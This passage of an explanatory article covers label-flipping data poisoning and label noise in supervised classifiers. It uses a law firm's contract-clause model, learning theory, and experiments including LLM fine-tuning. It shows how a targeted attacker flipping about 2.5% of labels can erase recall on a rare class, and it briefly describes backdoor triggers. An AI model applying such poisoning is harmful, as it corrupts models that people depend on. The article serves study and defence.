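# Data poisoning with mislabelled training examples, and how it degrades a supervised model over repeated training

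## What a wrong label is and how training uses it

In supervised learning, a program learns a task from examples that each pair an input with a label, the answer that a person or another program gave for that input. Training adjusts the program until its outputs agree with the labels. When the task is to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, each label names one class and the trained program is called a classifier. A wrong label is one that differs from the correct class of its example. Careless annotators and faulty software produce wrong labels, and an attacker can add them on purpose, which is one form of data poisoning. Training has no standard of correctness other than the labels, so a classifier trained on enough wrong ones learns to reproduce them.

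### A classifier for contract clauses

Suppose a law firm trains a model to sort contract clauses by type. For each clause, the model outputs a probability for every type, say 0.90 for indemnity, 0.04 for assignment and 0.06 for everything else, and the firm's software files the clause under the most probable type. In the training data, some indemnity clauses are mislabelled as "assignment". Real classifiers work with both types. *LegalPro-BERT* (2024) lists 1,730 examples of "Assignments" and 347 of "Indemnity" in LEDGAR, a public collection of contract provisions.

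An indemnity clause obliges one party to cover another party's loss, which can exceed the value of the contract itself. In *Rossmoor Sanitation, Inc. v. Pylon, Inc.* (1975), a contractor had agreed to build a pump station and sewer lines for $88,000 and to indemnify the owner against all claims arising from the work. A trench caved in, killing one worker and injuring another, and the survivor and the dead man's heirs won about $267,000 from the owner. The Supreme Court of California, in an opinion by Mosk, held that the indemnity clause covered the loss, so the contractor and its insurer had to bear it.

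An assignment clause determines whether a party may transfer its rights or duties under the contract to someone else. *CUAD* (2021), a dataset of annotated commercial contracts, frames this clause type for reviewers as a question of whether a transfer to a third party requires consent or notice.

A lawyer who searches the firm's files for indemnities will not find one labelled "assignment", and the deadline for claiming under it can pass unnoticed. National Law Review's *Notice Requirements for Indemnity Claims* describes a 2020 English case, Towergate v Hopkinson, in which the buyer of a financial advice company held an indemnity against mis-selling claims. The contract required notice as soon as possible and in any event within seven years. The buyer gave notice within the seven years, but a year after the claims had come to light, and the court ruled that it could not claim. The dispute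 did not involve software, but a misfiled clause can cause a similar delay. Sometimes a lawyer needs the indemnity and assignment clauses together. Arnold & Porter's *Proactive Strategies for Commercial Indemnification Disputes* (2026) advises companies to check the requirements for assigning contractual rights before a merger, so that the right entity can enforce the indemnity afterwards.

### One training step, with a right label and a wrong one

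Training starts with a prediction. The model computes probabilities from the clause and its weights, which are a large set of adjustable numbers.

The second step scores the prediction against the given label. The score is the loss, and classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labelled class:

loss = −ln p(given label)

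For the clause above, the loss is −ln 0.90, about 0.11, if the tag is "indemnity" and −ln 0.04, about 3.2, if the tag is "assignment". The text and the prediction are the same in both cases.

The third step changes the weights a little, in the direction that lowers the loss. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write the change for a small batch B of examples in this way:

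θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇ [ (1/|B|) · Σ ℓ( f(x; θ(old)), ỹ ) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, f(x; θ) is its output on clause x, ℓ is the loss, and η is the step size. The symbol ∇ marks the gradient, the direction in which the average loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The given label, right or wrong, is ỹ. The true class, y in the survey's notation, does not appear in the formula, so the procedure cannot distinguish a large loss caused by a bad prediction from one caused by a wrong label.

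Before it outputs probabilities, the model computes a raw score for each class. With cross-entropy, one example raises the score of its labelled class in proportion to one minus that class's probability, and lowers every other class's score in proportion to its own probability. The correct tag on the clause above therefore raises the indemnity score by 0.10 units, while the wrong tag lowers it by 0.90 and raises the assignment score by 0.96. It takes roughly nine correctly tagged clauses of the same kind to restore the indemnity score after one wrong tag. A wrong label changes the scores most on clauses that the model already classifies well.

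The fourth step is to repeat the process, usually for several epochs, where an epoch is one pass over the whole training set. Song and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that deep neural networks have enough weights to fit a training set with any share of corrupted labels. The networks do this partly through memorization, which means fitting a single example's label using features peculiar to that example.

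### Accident and attack

Label noise is wrong labels that arise without intent to harm, by chance or by systematic mistake. Label poisoning, also known as label flipping, is wrong labels that someone puts into the training data on purpose. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Song and colleagues count the results of a label-flipping attack among "noisy labels", and *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) describes the most random kind of noise as the work of malicious labellers. Motive makes no difference to the update formula, but it affects the amount of damage because an attacker can pick which labels to change.

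*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) separates targeted attacks, which aim to change the model's behaviour on particular inputs, from untargeted attacks, which aim to degrade it across a wide range of inputs. Someone who wanted the invented firm to overlook its indemnities would be making a targeted attack, and could leave the labels on every other clause type unchanged.

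Honest experts disagree about labels. In *ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025), expert annotators rated how well contract clauses answered drafting queries, and they disagreed significantly on 21% of the ratings. Relevance is more subjective than clause type, so this figure doesn't estimate how often annotators would tag a clause wrongly. But some clauses fit two types. One of the dataset's top-rated examples caps a sponsor's obligations and then makes the other party indemnify the sponsor for any loss above the cap, so an annotator who may choose only one tag has to leave out either the cap or the indemnity.

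Label poisoning changes the labels of training examples but leaves their text unchanged. Two related kinds of attack alter the text. In an attack on the inputs, the attacker alters the examples and keeps their original labels, so *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also calls it a "clean-label attack". In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden trigger during training, such as an odd phrase, and later puts the same trigger into an input to cause the error.

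### Three patterns of wrong labels

Researchers describe the pattern of wrong labels with a transition matrix, a table whose entry T(i, j) is the probability that an example of true class i is labelled j. The flip rate is the share of examples with a wrong label, either in the whole set or in one class.

Symmetric noise spreads wrong labels evenly over all the other classes. With c classes and a flip rate τ, a label stays correct with probability 1 − τ and changes to each of the other classes with probability τ/(c − 1). For example, an annotator who clicks at random would be equally likely to mislabel an indemnity clause as governing law, termination, insurance or assignment. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) gives two conventions for flip rates, so published rates need to be interpreted with care. The random replacement is always a wrong class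 under one convention but can be the true class under the other, in which case a nominal rate of 50% makes only 45% of the labels wrong with ten classes and 25% with two.

Pair noise mislabels examples of one class mostly as one other class. Their true class is the source class, and the wrong class they receive is the target class. If an import script at the firm converts the old code for indemnity into the tag "assignment" for part of the archive, indemnity is the source class and assignment is the target class. Song and colleagues treat pair noise as the strict case of asymmetric noise, in which some confusions are more likely than others. For example, an annotator is more likely to mistake a dog for a cat than for a fish.

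At similar flip rates, pair noise is harder to learn from than symmetric noise. *SIGUA* (2018) explains this with a five-class example. With pair noise at a 45% flip rate, 55% of the examples in a class keep the correct label and 45% get the same wrong one, so the correct label leads by 10 points. With symmetric noise at 50%, more labels are wrong, but they are split evenly among the four other classes. Each wrong label gets only 12.5% of the examples, and the correct label leads by 37.5 points.

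With instance-dependent noise, the probability of a wrong label depends on the example itself. An indemnity clause that extends its protection to each party's "successors and assigns" is more likely to be mislabelled as an assignment clause than one without those words. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) regards this pattern as a better model of real annotation errors, and simulates it by using a model's predictions and uncertainty to give each example its own flip rate. In the contract example, the errors occur alongside particular words, so the model can learn the annotators' mistake as if it were a rule about contracts.

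### Epochs and retraining rounds

"Repeated training rounds" can refer to the epochs of a single run, in which the model trains on the same clauses with the same tags each time. If 10% of the indemnity clauses are mistagged in the first epoch, the same 10% are still mistagged in the twentieth, and only how closely the weights fit them changes.

Repeated training can also mean a series of retraining rounds, in each of which developers train the model again or update it, usually with new data, and put it back into use. The flip rate can change from one round to the next. Suppose the firm begins with 400 correctly tagged indemnity clauses and adds 100 more each quarter, half of them wrongly tagged "assignment". The flip rate within the class is 10% after one quarter and 25% after four, and it approaches 50% if the additions continue. If the firm fixes the source of the mistake after four quarters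 but leaves the old labels uncorrected, four more quarters of correct additions lower the rate to about 17%. The rate is harder to predict when the firm uses the model's own outputs to tag new clauses, because an error in one round can become a label in the next.

Repeated epochs within a run and repeated retraining on new data may need different remedies. Training for fewer epochs can limit how closely the model fits the wrong labels already in the training set, but it does not stop new ones from being added next quarter.

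### Accuracy and recall

Accuracy is the share of all clauses that the model files correctly. Recall for a class is the share of its true members that the model assigns to it. When the damaged class is rare, accuracy can stay high while recall on that class falls sharply. The following table gives invented results for two versions of the firm's model, tested on the same 1,000 clauses.

| True class | Clauses in the test | Filed correctly after training on correct labels | Filed correctly after training on wrong labels |
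|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | 50 | 45 | 10 |
| Assignment | 950 | 940 | 940 |
| Both | 1,000 | 985 | 950 |

Accuracy slips from 98.5% to 95%, which a busy team might put down to chance. Recall on indemnity clauses drops from 90% to 20%.

Overall accuracy is the average of the classes' recalls, weighted by each class's share of the test. If recall falls by 70 points in a class that makes up 5% of the test, accuracy falls by 3.5 points. In a test of only indemnity and assignment clauses in LEDGAR's proportions, about one to five, the same fall in indemnity recall would lower accuracy by nearly 12 points, and somebody would probably notice. But a working classifier has dozens of clause types, so each type's share is small, and much of a contract may belong to none of them. In *CUAD*, the labelled clauses of all types together make up about 10% of a contract on average.

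Evaluators can choose a measure that rare classes affect more, such as macro F1. The F1 score of a class combines its recall with its precision, the share of the clauses assigned to that class that belong there. Macro F1 averages these scores, giving every class equal weight. For the table above, it falls from 0.92 to 0.63. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual learning of frontier models, includes a test of yes/no questions about contract clauses in which the great majority of examples are negative. It scores the test by macro F1 so that always guessing the majority answer gains nothing.

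All of these figures assume that the test labels are correct. If the firm draws its test clauses from the same faulty archive, the test can fail to reveal the errors. In the extreme case, all 40 indemnity clauses that the damaged model misfiles are also labelled "assignment" in the test set. The firm would then measure an accuracy of 99% and an indemnity recall of 100%, both better than the sound model's scores in the table. To measure the real loss, the firm needs a trusted set, which is a small number of examples with carefully checked labels that it keeps out of training.

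## What mathematical theory predicts

The theory of wrong labels treats training as choosing, from a set of candidate rules for sorting clauses, the one that disagrees least often with the given labels. Whether that rule also makes the fewest mistakes about the true types depends at least as much on the pattern of the wrong labels as on their number.

Most of the results belong to a framework called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Servedio (2025) sets out its assumptions in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. Examples are drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and a target rule from a class known in advance gives each example its correct label. The learning algorithm must, with high probability, output a rule whose error on new examples from the same distribution is below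 a chosen limit ε. Theorists then add wrong labels to this setting, by methods that range from flipping labels at random to letting an adversary choose them.

### Symmetric noise with two classes

Suppose the firm's archive holds only indemnity and assignment clauses, and a software fault swaps each tag with probability η (eta), regardless of the clause's text or type. Theorists call this random classification noise, a model Angluin and Laird proposed in 1988.

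Let R be a rule's true error, the share of clauses whose type it gets wrong. The rule can disagree with a tag in two ways:

- The rule is wrong and the tag is right, with probability (1 − η)R.
- The rule is right and the tag is wrong, with probability η(1 − R).

If both are wrong they agree, because there are only two types. The sum is therefore

error measured on noisy labels = (1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R

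*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses this identity to show that random flips preserve the ranking of rules as long as η is below one half. At a flip rate of 20%, a rule with a true error of 2% disagrees with 21.2% of the tags, and a rule with a true error of 10% disagrees with 26%. The flips raise both disagreement rates, but the more accurate rule still has the lower one. The ranking holds even when none of the candidate rules is perfect.

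If a share η of the tags is wrong, a perfect rule disagrees with that share, so a model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. The firm could train on tags that are 20% wrong and still get a model that makes no mistakes. The firm would have trouble noticing, because the model would score only 80% on test clauses mislabelled at the same rate.

By the same arithmetic, if a clause with a certain wording is an indemnity with probability p, it is tagged "indemnity" with probability η + (1 − 2η)p. When η is 20%, that probability stays between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that reproduces the tag probabilities exactly will classify every clause as before, but with less confidence.

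At η = 1/2 the term with R vanishes. Every rule then disagrees with half the tags, and no amount of data can separate a good rule from a bad one. Above one half, the ranking reverses. At 60%, the rule with a true error of 2% disagrees with 59.6% of the tags, while the rule with a true error of 10% disagrees with only 58%. The rule that fits best is the one that always labels indemnities as assignments and vice versa.

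### The cost in data

The identity describes averages over unlimited data. In a finite archive, wrong tags can by chance make the worse rule fit at least as well as the better one. Suppose two rules disagree on only ten training clauses, and the better rule is right about all ten. The worse rule fits the tags at least as well whenever five or more of the ten tags are wrong. The chance of this is about 3% at a flip rate of 20%, and 37% at a flip rate of 40%. With fifty such clauses, the chance at a 40% flip rate falls to about 10%.

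A learning algorithm has to avoid this accident for every bad rule in its class at once. Angluin and Laird proved that a finite class H containing the right rule is safe, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples m satisfies

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

Here |H| is the number of rules in the class. If the algorithm knows only an upper limit on the flip rate, that limit replaces η. The factor (1 − 2η)² comes from the identity. The gap between the disagreement rates of the perfect rule and a rule with error ε is ε on clean labels, but shrinks to ε(1 − 2η) on noisy labels. The sample must be large enough to measure each rule's disagreement rate to within half of that gap. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many examples.

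| Flip rate | Examples needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

For a class of a million rules, with ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives a sample size of about 14,000 with clean labels, 39,000 at a flip rate of 20%, and 350,000 at 40%. These totals are sufficient but not always necessary, so the ratios in the table are a better guide. Diochnos notes that Laird later found a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

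This loss of information affects rare classes first. By the same ratios, 400 indemnity clauses with 20% of their tags flipped carry about as much information as 144 clean ones, and with 40% flipped, about as much as 16. The firm may therefore have too few indemnity clauses even if it has hundreds of thousands of clauses in all.

### More than two classes

With more classes, evenly spread errors do less harm because they split the vote. With c classes and a flip rate τ, a rule that is right about a clause disagrees with its tag with probability τ. A rule that is wrong agrees with the tag only if the flip happens to land on the same wrong class, which has probability τ/(c − 1). The identity becomes

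error measured on noisy labels = τ + (1 − τc/(c − 1))R

With two classes, this reduces to the earlier formula. With ten classes and half the tags wrong, the factor in front of R is still 0.44, so the better rule still scores clearly better. The factor reaches zero at τ = (c − 1)/c. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) calls this the tipping point and puts it at 90% for ten classes. For a firm with forty clause types, it would be 97.5%.

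The tipping point applies only when there is plenty of data. With ten classes and 80% of the labels wrong, the correct label appears on 20% of a class's examples and each wrong label on about 9%. In a small sample, chance can easily hide that lead.

Having more classes gives no such protection against pair noise. Once the faulty import script has mislabelled more than half of the indemnity clauses, "assignment" becomes their most common tag, however many other clause types the firm uses.

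### When the flips run one way

Pair noise also shifts the boundary between two classes at noise rates well below 50%. Suppose the script mistags 30% of indemnity clauses as assignment but tags every assignment clause correctly. A clause that is an indemnity with probability p now has the tag "indemnity" with probability 0.7p. An ideal learner, which has unlimited data and always predicts the more probable tag, predicts "indemnity" only if 0.7p exceeds 0.5. So p must now exceed about 0.714 instead of 0.5.

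Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give the general threshold. If a is the share of indemnity clauses tagged "assignment" and b the share of assignment clauses tagged "indemnity", the learner requires

p > (1/2 − b) / (1 − a − b)

When a and b are equal and below one half, the threshold stays at 0.5, so symmetric noise doesn't move the decision boundary. When b is zero, the threshold rises to 0.556 if a is 10%, 0.625 if a is 20% and 0.833 if a is 40%.

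Mislabelling changes the predictions for borderline clauses first. If 65 of 100 clauses of an ambiguous kind are really indemnities, the ideal learner trained on clean tags calls all 100 indemnities and makes 35 mistakes. After the script has run, only about 46 of the 100 have the tag "indemnity", so the learner calls them all assignments and makes 65 mistakes. For a plainer kind of clause, with 98 indemnities in every 100, about 69 still have the tag "indemnity" and the predictions don't change. A model can therefore do well on typical indemnities while it misses those with unusual drafting, which a lawyer may most need help to find.

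Flips concentrated on doubtful clauses can lower accuracy even at low rates. A clause with p = 0.55 switches class once the flip rate for clauses of its kind passes 9%. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* concludes more generally that even a few wrong labels can reduce accuracy when they cluster at the border between classes.

If more than half of the indemnity clauses are mislabelled as assignments, the ideal learner finds no indemnities at all, though it still classifies assignment clauses correctly. At 60%, even a clause that is certainly an indemnity is tagged as one only 40% of the time. On indemnity clauses, a perfect rule therefore disagrees with 60% of the tags, while a rule that always answers "assignment" disagrees with only 40%. Up to 50%, theory predicts no loss on clear clauses and a gradual decline on doubtful ones.

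The tags still hold information past that point, because the tag "indemnity" remains more common on true indemnities than on anything else. Natarajan and colleagues prove that changing the cut-off on the tag probability restores the clean rule as long as a + b is below one. The cut-off falls from 0.5 to 0.35 in the 30% case and to 0.2 at 60%. The firm would have to know its flip rates to set the cut-off directly, but in their experiments the researchers tuned the correction on held-out data instead.

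### Noise models in order of severity

Theorists rank the models of label corruption by how much freedom they give the process, or the person, behind the errors.

| Model | Which examples it can corrupt | What it can change | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Each with the same probability η | Label | With enough data, the right rule wins for any η below 1/2 |
| Massart noise | Each with its own probability, at most η | Label | The ideal rule stays the same, but fast algorithms may miss it |
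| Adversarial labels (agnostic model) | Any that the adversary picks | Label | Slightly more than ε/2 of the labels can force an error of ε |
| Malicious noise | A random share η | Label and input | No algorithm keeps its error below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε) |
| Nasty noise | Any that the adversary picks | Label and input | The best error is 2η |

Only malicious and nasty noise let an adversary change the text of a clause as well as its tag.

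Massart noise is instance-dependent noise in which the probability of a wrong label never exceeds a bound η below one half, so the correct label is always more probable. Some examples can therefore be mislabelled less often than under random classification noise, which mislabels every example with probability η. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification Under Misspecification* that these lower rates can break algorithms designed for a fixed rate.

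The identity shows how uneven noise can lead training to choose a worse rule. A mistake on a clause with flip rate η(x) adds 1 − 2η(x) to the noisy error, so mistakes on noisier clauses count for less. Suppose annotators mistag 40% of long clauses and no short ones. Rule A is wrong about long clauses that make up 6% of the archive, and rule B is wrong about short clauses that make up 2%. A's mistakes add 1.2 percentage points to the noisy error and B's add 2, so training would choose A even though it makes three times as many mistakes. If the perfect rule is among the candidates, it still has a lower noisy error than both. Under Massart noise, therefore, choosing the best rule can depend on whether the model class contains the perfect one, whereas random classification noise preserves the ranking in either case.

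Chen and colleagues study halfspaces, rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off. Their algorithm runs in a reasonable time and reaches an error, measured on the noisy labels, of at most η plus a small margin, where η is the highest flip rate anywhere in the data. If η is 30% and the average flip rate is 5%, the algorithm guarantees only an error of at most about 30%, while the right rule would have an error of 5%. They also prove that a broad family of algorithms, which includes every known method for Massart noise, cannot close this gap efficiently for all distributions. In their experiments on the UCI Adult dataset, a table of demographic records, adding noise outside a minority group sometimes made an ordinary algorithm's predictions much worse for that group.

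When a hostile person mislabels examples, the damage depends on whether that person also chooses them. Suppose the firm hands out clauses at random and a dishonest annotator receives a share η of them, below one half. Sloan proved, as Diochnos recounts, that the number of examples that is enough under random flips is also enough here. The annotator does the most damage by flipping every tag, because each tag left correct adds one agreement to the right rule's count and at most one to any bad rule's.

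An attacker who chooses which clauses to mislabel needs far fewer flips. Suppose the archive holds 10,000 clauses, 500 of them indemnities, and the attacker retags 251 indemnities as assignments. That is about 2.5% of all labels. If the model cannot tell the retagged indemnities from the others, it follows the majority and labels all 500 as assignments. Its overall error is then 5%, and its recall on indemnities is zero. If the 251 flips were random, only about 13 would hit indemnities. Diochnos gives a formal version for a class of simple rules over strings of zeros and ones, in which flipping slightly more than ε/2 of the labels is enough to raise the error to ε. He calls this poisoning and reserves "noise" for errors whose positions nobody chooses, though an import fault that happened to hit 251 of the 500 indemnities would do the same damage.

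In the agnostic model, the labels can come from any source. An algorithm succeeds if its rule agrees with the labels it receives nearly as often as the best rule in its class does. In the example above, a classifier that labels every clause as an assignment meets that standard perfectly. The standard is still hard to meet in general. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Daniely that learning halfspaces in the agnostic model is computationally hard, even if the algorithm only has to do slightly better than guessing.

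In the malicious noise model, an adversary controls a random share η of the examples and can replace each one entirely. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε). For an error of 5%, the limit on η is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

The proof needs only two kinds of clause. Suppose 95% of clauses are of a common kind that two rival rules classify alike, and 5% are of a rare kind that they classify differently. The firm collects 2,100 examples, of which the adversary controls 100. The 2,000 honest examples include about 100 rare clauses, all correctly tagged. The adversary makes all 100 of its examples rare clauses with the wrong tag. The training set now holds about 100 rare clauses with each tag, and it would look the same if the rival rule were the true one. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay equal. Any algorithm that picks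 the right rule in one case picks the wrong one in the other, and then misclassifies 5% of clauses.

The adversary can do this because it can change inputs as well as tags. If it could change only the tags on those 100 random examples, only about five of them would be rare clauses. Correct tags on rare clauses would then outnumber wrong ones by about 100 to 5.

The order in the table is not strict, because the ability to choose which examples to corrupt is separate from the ability to rewrite them. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares malicious noise with nasty noise, in which the adversary sees the whole dataset before choosing what to corrupt. For deterministic rules and a corruption rate of η, the best achievable error is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise. At a corruption rate of 4.8%, that is about 5%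 and 9.5%. The attack on the firm's indemnities also produces error at twice the corruption rate, even though it changes no text. So at equal rates, an attacker who picks which labels to flip can do more damage than one who rewrites whole examples at random positions.

Blanc and colleagues also ask how much the choice of examples matters to algorithms with limited running time. If an algorithm must work for any distribution of inputs, the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent, apart from the extra error. If the distribution is fixed, then under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any chosen factor there is a problem in which efficient algorithms can tolerate that many times more malicious noise than nasty noise.

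### When the loss function upsets the ranking

All these results count every mistake equally. This count is hard to minimise in training because it changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. Training therefore lowers a smooth substitute, such as cross-entropy, in which confident mistakes add more to the total. Natarajan and colleagues, drawing on work by Manwani and Sastry, say that simply minimising the loss on noisy labels is promising only when the loss is the mistake count or squared error.

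Boosting combines simple classifiers into a weighted vote. Many boosting algorithms minimise a convex loss instead of directly minimising the number of mistakes. Under such a loss, the penalty for a mistake keeps growing as the classifier becomes more confident in it. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2010) prove that for every loss of this kind, and every flip rate above zero and below one half, there is a dataset that is easy to learn from clean labels but on which the algorithm gets half the examples wrong once the labels are noisy.

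The dataset has only four examples, each with two features and the true label +1. Here γ is a small positive number:

- one "large margin" example at (1, 0)
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ)
- two identical "penalizers" at (γ, −γ)

A rule that uses only the sign of the first feature classifies all four examples correctly. When each label is flipped with a small probability, some copies of the large-margin example are mislabelled. A large weight on the first feature makes the model very confident about that example, so each mislabelled copy adds a large loss. Training therefore keeps the first weight low and relies on the second feature. The puller affects the second weight more than the penalizers do, so that weight grows until the model misclassifies both penalizers.

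The theorem covers cross-entropy, among other losses. With a flip rate of 10% and γ = 0.01, the average loss is lowest when the weight is about 2.3 on the first feature and 18.8 on the second. Each penalizer then scores 0.01 × (2.3 − 18.8), or about −0.17, so the model classifies both as negative.

Mislabelled examples affect some convex losses more than others. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) compares two boosting methods on a flipped example that lies far on the wrong side of the decision boundary. If the example's score is −5, AdaBoost's exponential loss is about 148 and LogitBoost's logarithmic loss is about 5. LogitBoost is therefore much more robust, though the theorem applies to it as well. Long and Servedio prove that neither stopping training early nor capping the total weight prevents the failure. Other boosting algorithms, which build a branching series of decisions instead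 of a weighted vote, tolerate random flips.

Later authors often interpret the theorem as showing a limitation of convex losses in general. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects examples, including a claim that any method based on such a loss is inherently ill-suited to random label noise. In *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) argue instead that the failure comes from the model class, linear separators, rather than the loss or the algorithm.

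Long and Servedio's explanation fits this narrower reading. Their proof relies on a linear rule having to choose between a few errors with high loss and many with low loss, and they note that a model free to take any form could give all its errors the same low loss. With unlimited data and no restriction on its form, a model trained by cross-entropy learns the probability that each kind of clause has the tag. Under symmetric noise, that probability crosses one half exactly where the true one does. The theorem is therefore a warning mainly about simple models, such as a logistic regression on word counts, which a small firm might well use. It also concerns a dataset constructed to make such models fail, and it gives no estimate of how often real contracts resemble that dataset.

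A more flexible model avoids this problem but needs more data. In Angluin and Laird's formula, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. For infinite classes, a measure of the class's complexity replaces the logarithm. Deep networks are at the high end of this range of complexity. Fitting every wrong label sometimes does little harm on new examples, which theorists call benign overfitting. The ranking argument no longer guarantees this, because a network that has memorized every wrong label disagrees with none of its training data, while the perfect rule disagrees with a share η of it.

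## Experiments that vary the share of wrong labels

Theory does not guarantee the accuracy of a network that can memorize every label in its training set when some of those labels are wrong, so researchers measure the damage by experiment. They usually start with a dataset whose labels they trust, replace a known share of the training labels with wrong ones, train a model on the result, and test it on examples with unchanged labels. The damage is the difference in accuracy between this model and one trained on the original labels.

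The training set normally stays the same size, so each wrong label replaces a correct one. Results can also vary by chance, because the initial weights, the order of the examples and the choice of labels to flip can all differ between runs. Researchers can measure this variation by repeating a run with several random seeds, the numbers that determine these choices. Several of the experiments below include only one run per condition, so small differences between their results are unreliable.

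### Adding wrong labels to a fixed stock of correct ones

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, separated the effect of gaining wrong labels from that of losing correct ones by keeping every correctly labelled training image and adding copies with random labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, a convolutional network still classified 91% of the test images correctly when each correct label came with 100 random ones. One random label in ten is right by chance, so about 89% of the labels were wrong, just below the 90% tipping point for ten classes.

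On harder tasks the researchers added fewer random labels. They reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, with ten random labels for each correct one. On ImageNet they reached 70% with five random labels for each correct one, counting an answer as right if the correct class was among the network's top five guesses. Simpler models did worse. A perceptron, which only adds up weighted pixel values, scored 40% on MNIST with 100 random labels for each correct one.

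The minimum number of correct labels the network needed grew with the noise. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. Sample-size theory predicts nearly the same growth. Adding α random labels per correct one shrinks the gap between a good rule's score and a bad rule's by a factor of 1 + α, so the whole training set must grow in proportion to (1 + α)². Since only one label in every 1 + α is the correct one supplied, the number of correct labels must grow in proportion to 1 + α. Going from ten to fifty random labels per correct one should therefore multiply the number of correct labels needed by 51/11, or about 4.6. The measured factor was 5.

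Rolnick and colleagues conclude that losing correct examples does more harm than gaining wrong ones. In a real archive, both usually happen together. If the law firm mistags 100 of its 500 indemnity clauses, it gains 100 wrong examples and keeps only 400 correct ones.

At each noise level, the researchers also tried four step sizes and kept the one that performed best. Noisier data generally needed smaller steps, an adjustment that a firm may not make if it doesn't know its flip rate.

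### Older classifiers at flip rates of 5% to 20%

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, used the fixed-size design on three kinds of model that are simpler than deep networks. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) score each class by a weighted sum of the pixels, but they minimise different losses. The third model, a random forest, takes a vote among 100 decision trees. The researchers trained each model on 8,000 images, either MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, with a random wrong label on 5%, 10% or 20% of them. They then tested the models on 2,000 other images.

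| Dataset and model | Accuracy with clean labels | Points lost at 5% | Points lost at 10% | Points lost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
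| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The forest lost less than one point in every condition, while the linear models lost about 5 to 7 points at 20% noise. With ten classes and symmetric noise at that rate, an ideal learner with unlimited data would lose nothing. The linear models may have fallen short of that ideal because about 800 images per class were too few for chance errors to average out. A linear rule trained on a smooth loss can also shift towards mislabelled examples, as in Long and Servedio's construction. The experiment doesn't separate these two possible causes. In a forest, a mislabelled image mainly affects the branches it falls into, and other trees can outvote the affected ones, which may explain the small losses.

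Khan and Abusaqer used one random seed throughout. With 2,000 test images, sampling error alone is about one percentage point for scores between 70% and 85%. The linear SVM scored slightly higher on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of labels wrong than with 10%, but this is no evidence that the extra noise helped. The same is true of the forest's result. The paper presents the flipped labels as an attack, but the researchers chose them at random, so accidental mislabelling at the same rate would do the same damage.

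### Language models at flip rates of 20% to 40%

Fine-tuning trains a language model for a particular task after it has learned general patterns from a large body of text, and usually needs far fewer examples than that earlier training. Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million weights), Qwen2 (half a billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). One task was to judge whether a Yelp review was positive or negative. Another was to answer a question about a passage, where a wrong label was an answer taken from some other example. Both tasks had 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. The question-answering score, F1, compares the words of the model's answer with those of the correct one.

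| Task and model | Clean labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |

On the reviews, the two smaller models lost little accuracy with 20% of labels wrong and much more with 40% wrong, where Qwen2 did only slightly better than guessing. The formula for two classes suggests a similar curve. By this formula, 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 3,600 clean ones when 20% are flipped, 1,600 when 30% are flipped and 400 when 40% are flipped.

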